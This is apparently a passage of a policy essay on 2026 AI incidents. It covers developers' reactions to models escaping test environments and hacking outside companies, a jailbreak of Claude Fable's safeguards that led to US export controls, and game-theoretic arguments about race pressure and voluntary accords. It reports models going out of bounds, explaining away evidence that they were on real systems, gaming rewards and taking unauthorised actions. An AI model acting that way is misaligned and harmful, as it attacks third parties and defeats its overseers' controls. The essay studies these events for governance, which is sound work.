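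Google defended its silence on the grounds that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised that it was inside a real company's systems. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that the company compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding security holes. Its head of security engineering said that the model had "acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the security startup Corridor, disagreed. He told the Wall Street Journal that the underlying problem was that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*.

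Part of the contrast with Anthropic comes from how the models behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but explained them away. A newer research model stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Companies can also change their minds about what caused an incident. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it attributed them to both. The alignment problems it listed were the models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both in system cards before they contributed to a real break-in.

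### What Anthropic learned from a rival

The best evidence that a rival's disclosure changed how Anthropic worked is that Anthropic took precautions against a failure it had seen mainly at OpenAI. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Claude had reached the internet through an open connection, so Anthropic's own incidents did not require stronger environments. Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure had made clear that it should strengthen them as well. It moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more secure environments and had unreleased models look for ways out. When it checked recent tests inside its own sealed environments, it found configuration mistakes but no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems.

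Anthropic also used OpenAI's published details to study a possible cause. Its researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out and attack simulated outside companies. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The simulations were as artificial as the blackmail scenarios, but a real break-in had already shown that such a situation could arise.

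OpenAI's disclosure does not explain all of Anthropic's caution that year. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and that spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic took all of these steps before the Hugging Face break-in, in response to what it was seeing in its own models and systems.

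The several-week pause in riskier training is also difficult to attribute to OpenAI. By August, Anthropic was dealing with its three incidents and a separate one in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic could have justified the pause with these incidents alone.

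### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI restricted some of its research immediately after discovering its role in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the part of training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for the company's latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

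OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported that internal evaluations prompted the first restrictions on Astra. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework also committed it to pause if a model reached the critical level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra had played no part in the break-in, so OpenAI might have paused some work that month even without it.

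The pause delayed research, and OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. However, OpenAI did not cite the incidents at Anthropic or Meta as reasons for the pause.

OpenAI's reaction to a smaller incident in September suggests its own experience had a lasting effect. On September 20 the company found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It contained the problem but still paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that training resumed 11 days later, after teams of agents had searched OpenAI's defences for weaknesses and staff had fixed what they found.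 From then on, OpenAI trained its frontier models without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

In May, OpenAI's staff had also seen agents reach the internet, but the company carried on. Four months later, it stopped its most important work over a similar sign. The Hugging Face incident is the most likely reason for the difference, though by then OpenAI was also under much closer scrutiny and was finding more cases in an ongoing review of its agents' past activity. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

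The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can stop a launch without a new disaster. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but found in internal tests that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). People who publish demonstrations of danger hope to have this effect on rivals. But OpenAI was acting on tests of its own model, and it was probably readier to believe them two months after the Hugging Face incident.

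Developers can also use tests inspired by an incident to support a launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and set up tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after those targets in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI used the result to help explain why it considered Astra safe enough to release, even though it had just rated the model's hacking ability as critical.

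### How much did outside pressure matter?

Outside pressure grew while the companies were changing their practices. In early August a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, and the White House invited leading developers to discuss voluntary cyber tests. By August 10 some members of Congress were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

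Investors were another audience. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. A company preparing such a sale has good reason to look responsible, since another break-in could ruin the sale, but also to keep releasing products.

Anthropic's halt and OpenAI's first restrictions came before most of the political pressure, so pressure is a poor explanation for them. The longer training pauses overlapped with the pressure, so their timing is weaker evidence of what caused them. A company may also act before anyone demands it because it anticipates the reaction once an incident becomes public.

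Gizmodo was more sceptical, arguing that both companies had mostly offered empty support for global rules while continuing their own development. This is a little harsh, since the pauses stopped work the companies wanted to do. But OpenAI continued other research and its work on customer products throughout its August pause, and by the end of that month Anthropic had resumed most of the training it had stopped.

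### The September launches

The releases that followed are the most obvious evidence against a broad slowdown. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic unveiled Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks later (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

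Launches are a rather poor measure of caution, however, because developers do most of a model's training well before they release it. A pause in August could delay the following winter's models without changing September's launches. The launches do show that the incidents did not persuade these companies to stop releasing more capable models. OpenAI, for example, released its most capable hacking model less than two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

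Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a post on September 15 that the industry did not need to slow down together and that each developer could slow its own work when safety required it. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking any rival to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). In his view, customers would reject agents that ignored their instructions, and companies were liable for harm their systems caused.

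If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta was willing to lose several months to its competitors without any assurance that they would slow down too. That is some evidence that a company can wait despite race pressure. But he described the delay as part of Meta's day-to-day work and did not attribute it to a rival's disclosure. Customers' preferences may also do little to prevent the kind of incident that Meta had just disclosed, because the victim was an outside service rather than a customer whose instructions the model had ignored.

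### Separating the explanations

Rivals' disclosures, companies' own incidents and political pressure all came within a few weeks of each other. Separating their effects would require controlling the order in which companies encounter them.

A testing company that works for several developers could run such an experiment. Whenever it finds a new weakness in one developer's model, it would follow the same steps:

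1. It tests the other developers' models for the same weakness.
2. It privately warns every developer about the rival's result. Half of them, chosen at random, also get the result for their own model. The rest get it a week later.
3. Evaluators inside each company record whether it stops tests, pauses training, adds safeguards or moves a launch.
4. The testing company publishes the finding on a random date after that week.

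The comparison should cover only developers whose models have the weakness. If those that have heard only about a rival's model act as often in the first week as those with results for their own, a rival's evidence is enough to prompt action. Waiting for their own results would show that they need evidence about their own models. A burst of activity after publication would suggest that developers are responding to outside pressure.

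Nobody could ethically hold back a warning about a severe danger for a week, so the experiment would have to use minor weaknesses, and companies may respond to those differently. It would also take time because it would need many warnings. Suppose that 30% of developers act on a rival's result alone and 50% act when they also have a result of their own. The experiment would need about 93 warnings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if every weakness affected five developers, it would need nearly forty weaknesses, and more in practice because one company's responses to different warnings are not independent.

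Investigators might get an answer sooner by studying a developer that searched its records after July 21, as Anthropic had urged other companies to do, and found no incidents. If that developer still tightened its tests or delayed a training run, an incident of its own could not explain the decision. Dated internal records could then show whether it decided before or after politicians and reporters started asking questions.

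## What happens when a developer takes the evidence to governments?

A developer that takes evidence of danger to officials is usually hoping for a rule that makes its competitors equally careful, which only a government can impose. If every developer has to do the same extra testing, the leader can take the time for it without losing its lead.

But a national rule does not constrain foreign developers. Karnofsky also warned that a briefing might only make officials want to deploy first. He thought anyone approaching a government should know how its officials were likely to react, ideally from relationships formed well beforehand.

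Anthropic's relationship with the US government was poor when the company began giving warnings in 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Trump administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelling the company a supply chain risk.

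### From a briefing to an executive order

In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security holes in software and combine them into working attacks. The company considered it too good at this for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. It first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

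Officials took the danger seriously. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to fix vulnerabilities. By early May the White House was also drafting an executive order on government review of new models before release. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) says that Anthropic's briefing had added to officials' growing anxiety about AI and security. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer's evidence moving a government towards a rule for the whole industry.

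On May 5, in the same week, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test their models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Five competing developers had now voluntarily agreed to let the same government body examine their models.

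On May 21, Trump postponed signing the executive order. The draft invited companies to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before public release. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among the technology leaders who had opposed the order. Anthropic's evidence had persuaded some officials, but the president was also listening to its competitors.

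Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that this version asks developers to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Partners often get a model well before the public does, so the notice period before public release may have shrunk by less than two thirds. Trump also told several agencies to develop classified tests for advanced models and to set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to share information about software vulnerabilities.

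Participation remained voluntary, so a company in a hurry could still skip the review and save up to a month. Amodei went much further, proposing mandatory third-party testing and government power to block releases that posed serious risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or AI systems improving themselves.

### How Anthropic lost its newest models

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of Fable's release several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

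Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem on a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

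The government acted only against Anthropic. On June 12 officials asked the company to withdraw the models, and Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify it. Officials then gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. Soon after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

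Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, Amazon had shown that someone could bypass a safeguard, but not that doing so gave an attacker anything new.

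White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, but security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the officials settled for less. On June 26 the Commerce Department let roughly 100 American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. Anthropic restored Fable the next day, after 18 days offline.

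By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more of customers' harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

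### Was Anthropic punished for its candour?

Other developers have a strong reason to stay quiet if the government imposed the controls because Anthropic had been open about its models' dangers, but the primary documents mostly suggest other reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the controls, Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government was reacting to a jailbreak. In a later account, Anthropic gave Amazon's report as the reason. The quoted passages of Lutnick's letters lifting the controls concern safeguards and future cooperation, not Anthropic's earlier warnings.

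Amazon's disclosure therefore appears to have been the immediate cause, though Anthropic wrote most of the available documents. But Anthropic's disclosures probably made the reaction harsher. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had helped set that bar by saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. A similar jailbreak might have alarmed the Treasury secretary less if the model's developer had never made such a claim.

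Anthropic also ran into trouble after telling the government about its customers. It had submitted a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved them. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post reported that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when officials asked. In this case, officials objected to which organisations Anthropic had given access, and hiding the list would probably have made matters worse once they found out.

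Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the models mattered too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have imposed the controls if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. That may be a convenient claim in hindsight, but it fits the order of events, since officials spent hours asking the company to withdraw the models voluntarily before they imposed the controls. The dispute with the Pentagon probably made things worse, although nobody has shown that it was decisive.

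OpenAI's experience suggests that silence would not have protected Anthropic for long. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes the request to the models' advanced capabilities. OpenAI had not planned to limit them this way, but it complied. The comparison is imperfect, because the dispute over Fable had already put officials on alert.

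Anthropic seems to have suffered mainly because it had a very capable model and refused to withdraw it when asked. Its warnings made officials more willing to believe the worst about a flaw that someone else reported. That is not the same as being punished for candour, but a cautious board at another company may not see much difference. The case could also discourage outside testing, because a developer that expects to lose its product within a day or two of a tester's phone call has a reason to allow fewer testers.

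### From one company to all of them?

The request to OpenAI could also suggest that a general rule was forming. The official who spoke to Axios said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Such a regime could lower race pressure, because a company gains less by finishing early if officials may hold its model back until they are satisfied, and its rivals face the same delay when they reach that level.

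But developers have to know what will satisfy the officials. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, complained that the requirements changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself". Ball was not neutral, since he was about to join OpenAI, but his complaint is supported by the Fable negotiations, in which officials first demanded a perfect safeguard and later accepted an imperfect one. If a developer can't tell whether more safety work would get its model approved sooner, it may spend the money on lobbying instead.

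A rule also provides little assurance if a court might strike it down. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the controls were on "very shaky legal ground". The legal powers behind them were not designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. A legal technology company sued over the controls, and four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to explain the legal basis for the controls.

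Both affected companies accepted some government role. Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

### The United Nations and China

The Associated Press reported that on September 23 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state, which no national government can do. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so a binding limit on AI would need the consent of the two countries most involved in the race.

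The two governments were already discussing something more modest, an AI incident alert system. Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The talks left out American controls on chip exports. The proposal came three days before the Security Council briefing, so the briefing cannot have prompted it. The companies' earlier warnings may have contributed. Bessent had discussed Mythos and talks with China in the same interview in May, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

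Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the alert system when they met at the White House later that week. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) relays the White House's claim that Xi had agreed to use it too.) But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had given much the same reason for postponing the executive order in May, before four months of incidents and warnings.

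Bessent set out plans for the dialogue on November 10. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the alert channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, with Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks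 and keep AI under human control.

An alert channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it, and a quick message could explain what had happened. But the channel would not give either country a reason to build AI more slowly, and nothing announced in Shenzhen limits the pace of development. The United States was also still trying to hold China back. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

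Exchanging test methods may do more to reduce race pressure in the long run. China has little reason to trust an American company's claim that AI is dangerous, especially when the American government wants to stay ahead. With a good test, Chinese researchers could check for themselves whether their own models show the same dangerous behaviour.

### Rules, costs and the wish to race

The responses in 2026 fall into three groups, and the companies' evidence played a different part in each.

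| Outcome | Examples | Part played by companies' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for all | The June executive order; informal approval of the most capable models | Anthropic's briefing probably helped to bring about the order, but compliance was voluntary. The approval process had no published criteria |
| Costs for the discloser | Fable's 18 days offline; Anthropic's new commitments to the government | Amazon's report was the trigger, and Anthropic's earlier warnings probably made the response harsher |
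| A stronger wish to race | Faster military adoption of AI; Trump's refusal to slow down | Unclear, since both fit policies that came before the briefings |

The rules came closest to what a worried developer would want, but they left most of the race pressure in place. A reckless company can refuse a voluntary review, and the White House Accord of September was also voluntary.

Karnofsky's warning is harder to test. In June Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the NSA reportedly kept its access to Mythos under a waiver despite the government's dispute with Anthropic. An intelligence agency that learns of an excellent hacking tool will want to use it. But the Pentagon had already planned to become an "AI-first fighting force", so there is no good evidence that the briefings made it hurry, though they may have had that effect in private.

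Bessent's remarks in May show how officials can take a warning seriously and still want to race. He doubted there would be talks with China if China were ahead. On this view, the United States has to keep its lead to negotiate about safety. But Chinese officials could reason the same way, and then each country would try to get ahead before making concessions.

### Why should officials believe a company?

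A warning from an AI company can also advertise its product. When Anthropic says that its model can hack better than nearly every human expert, a bank may take that as a reason to buy it. Strict rules may also favor large developers over small ones, because large developers can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators.

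A developer's warning is weaker evidence when the developer benefits from being believed, though it may still be true. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Its developer would warn them 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, because the publicity is useful. The warning should then raise the officials' estimate only to 27%. Now suppose that giving a warning would hurt the developer, so it would warn them 50% of the time if the model were dangerous and only 5% of the time if it were not. The same warning should then raise their estimate to 71%.

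Anthropic's claims were more believable because it had made a costly decision in April not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Amazon's warning about Fable was credible for a similar reason, since Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the government restricted Anthropic's models. However, Amazon also develops its own AI models, so it has something to gain when a competitor is in trouble.

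Anthropic had spent two months telling officials how dangerous its technology was, but in June it needed to convince them that Fable was safe. Officials who had believed the warning had good reason to doubt the reassurance, because the company was now trying to get its product back on sale.

Outside testing helps with both kinds of claim. Suppose the officials whose estimate rose only to 27% consult a tester that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the tester finds danger, their estimate should rise to 75%. This holds only if the tester works independently. A tester that repeats the developer's experiments, or sees only results the developer has chosen, adds much less evidence.

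The experts who defended Fable were independent to different degrees. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, since the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That finding would be more convincing if CAISI published it. Even then, CAISI is independent of the companies but is part of the administration, in the department that imposed the controls.

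The classified tests in Trump's June order may convince officials, but a rival that cannot see the results learns nothing from them about how careful its competitors are.

Officials also have to wait for the evidence before they act. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tried to defeat its safeguards. According to Anthropic, they spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The US government had its own testers' findings to compare with Amazon's, but it imposed the controls about a day after Jassy's call.

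Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic would benefit if Amazon's discovery scored low on this scale. But anyone with access to the prompts and a few competing models can check how much ability a jailbreak adds, and officials could have asked CAISI to do that before sending the letter.

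## Can shared standards and laws protect a developer that slows down?

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and influence to rivals that don't. Shared standards could protect it by giving it good reason to expect its rivals to slow down too. Laws could go further by penalizing developers that race. Whether standards are enough or laws are needed depends on how much a developer would gain by going fast while everyone else is careful.

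### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The table gives one developer's payoff, which combines its profits with the value of avoiding a disaster. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both are careful. But a careful developer gets nothing if its rival is fast, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the rival is careful with probability p, caution pays 4p on average and speed pays 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Caution is at least as good when

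4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

Karnofsky's two companies that race because each fears the other are in this position. A voluntary standard with no penalty would be enough if it made each developer at least two-thirds sure that the other would be careful. If a shared alignment method made safety easier and so raised the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 1, each developer would need to be only half sure.

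The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will be careful. Suppose each rival has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others, and a single fast rival would leave a careful developer with nothing. The chance that all are careful is about 73% with three rivals, which is high enough, but falls to 65.6% with four, which is just too low.

Now suppose that the first company to finish wins a huge market, so that being fast against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Being fast is then better than being careful whatever the rival does, because it is worth 5 rather than 4 if the rival is careful and 2 rather than 0 if the rival is fast. Both developers race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by being careful. This is a strict prisoner's dilemma, so assuring each developer that its rival will be careful isn't enough on its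 own to stop the race.

A penalty of more than 2 for being fast makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does, because it lowers the payoff for speed to less than 3 against a careful rival and less than 0 against a fast one. A smaller penalty can still help. With a penalty of 1.5, caution is worthwhile for a developer that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful, so a weak law combined with some assurance might be as effective as a strong one. But developers have to expect the penalty to be enforced. If regulators catch only half of those who break the rule, the penalty has to be above 4 to make caution always better.

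### Safety frameworks

Voluntary standards began with rules that companies wrote for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. It sorted models into levels, loosely based on laboratory safety levels for dangerous microbes, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

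OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies, including Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to write frameworks of their own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The idea had spread from one company to most of its main rivals in eight months, apparently much faster than any of the alignment methods discussed earlier.

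Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce any change.

Anthropic went further with version 3 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. It now relies more on publishing roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks.

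Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In the game above, the careful developer is the one that chooses caution and gets 0. Anthropic also thought that a single company could not realistically achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

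Critics saw the change as the failure of self-regulation. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the policy, told TIME that without firm thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

A company that expects its rivals to race is probably right that pausing alone would achieve little. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are close offers no protection in a close race, when everyone needs it most. Anthropic did pause its riskier training for several weeks that August, six months after dropping the pledge. So a company may still pause without having promised to, though its rivals can't count on it.

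A conditional promise can still help if rivals can meet the condition by being cautious themselves. Suppose the leading developer promises to pause if its main rivals do, and lets outsiders check that it keeps its word. The rivals then know that if they pause, the leader will too. If the promise instead depends on the size of the lead, rivals can trigger the pause only by falling further behind.

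### Calls to slow down together

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition about competitive pressure, wanted the labs to coordinate.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. It proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to accept whatever its rivals did. Companies would then coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate globally. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg, as described earlier, rejected a joint slowdown.

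Public agreement of this kind is weaker evidence of a developer's plans than it seems. In the game, a developer that plans to be fast gets 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival is also fast. It therefore wants its rival to be careful, and would publicly support caution even though it doesn't plan to be careful itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990. Amodei's first step is more convincing than the endorsements because evaluators inside a company can check what the company does. His second step might require the antitrust exemption that Congress was considering.

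### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

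Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set dates. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) are:

- **By December 31, 2026**, each company should form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. These cover areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and include making sure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways.
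- **By January 31, 2027**, each company should have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The Accord has some strengths. It includes Google and Meta, which have stayed out of other agreements. Its controls on access to computer systems address the failures behind the summer's break-ins, and its dates make it easier to notice when a company has done nothing.

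But the companies hire their own auditors, and are due to have minimum standards only a month after the hiring deadline. Neither account of the meeting mentions a duty to publish the auditors' findings. If a developer can't read the results of a rival's audit, the audit does little to help it decide whether it can safely wait. The milestones also set no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so companies could offset part of the safety gain by moving faster, as in Gan's model.

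### The Paris call

On November 9, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a second voluntary agreement. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems when something goes wrong.

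France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord.

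CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement. The Government of the Netherlands lists the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as a diplomatic statement, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The lack of shared risk limits, which Stanciuc also noted, may matter more than the lack of a penalty. Two developers can sincerely promise to shut down a dangerous system and still disagree about when a system is dangerous. Each would then have trouble telling whether the other had broken its promise, so the promise would provide little assurance.

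Early warnings are more promising because a company that hears about a new kind of failure can check its own models at once, as Anthropic did in July. It does not have to agree on a limit first.

### The planned Standards Authority

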